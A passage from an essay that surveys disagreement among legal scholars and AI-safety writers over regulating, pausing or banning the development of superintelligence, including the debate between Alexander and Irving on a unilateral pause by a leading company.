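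Legal scholars disagree about what to do when nobody can estimate the probability of catastrophe. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes John McGinnis, who sees "an overwhelming case" against regulating AI for existential risks now because it would impede extraordinary benefits. Cass Sunstein, a leading critic of the precautionary principle, thinks a large margin of safety makes sense against a potential catastrophe of unknown probability. Such a margin could justify binding limits, but it doesn't determine how tight they should be. The 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* goes further and calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence.

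*The Problem* (2024), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, says that the expected outcome of building superintelligence with anything like current methods is human extinction. This premise is much stronger than the one behind the insurance argument, and anyone who believes it has good reason to want a ban. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing the mistakes of regulating too much and too little. She thinks the first would do almost no harm compared with the second, and that people would restart AI development if they had stopped it needlessly. Bostrom would answer that delay also causes deaths.

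People who fear the same catastrophe disagree about what to do. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, thinks a global pause offers the best chance of survival, but he opposes the idea that a safety-minded company must stop regardless of what its rivals do. If the race continues, he wants such companies to keep their lead and use it at the last moment to study systems just short of superintelligence. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes instead that one leading company stop training more capable models now, move the staff to safety and products, and resume if nobody follows. They disagree mostly about whether rivals would also pause and when a lead is most useful, and a better estimate of the chance of superintelligence would not settle either question.
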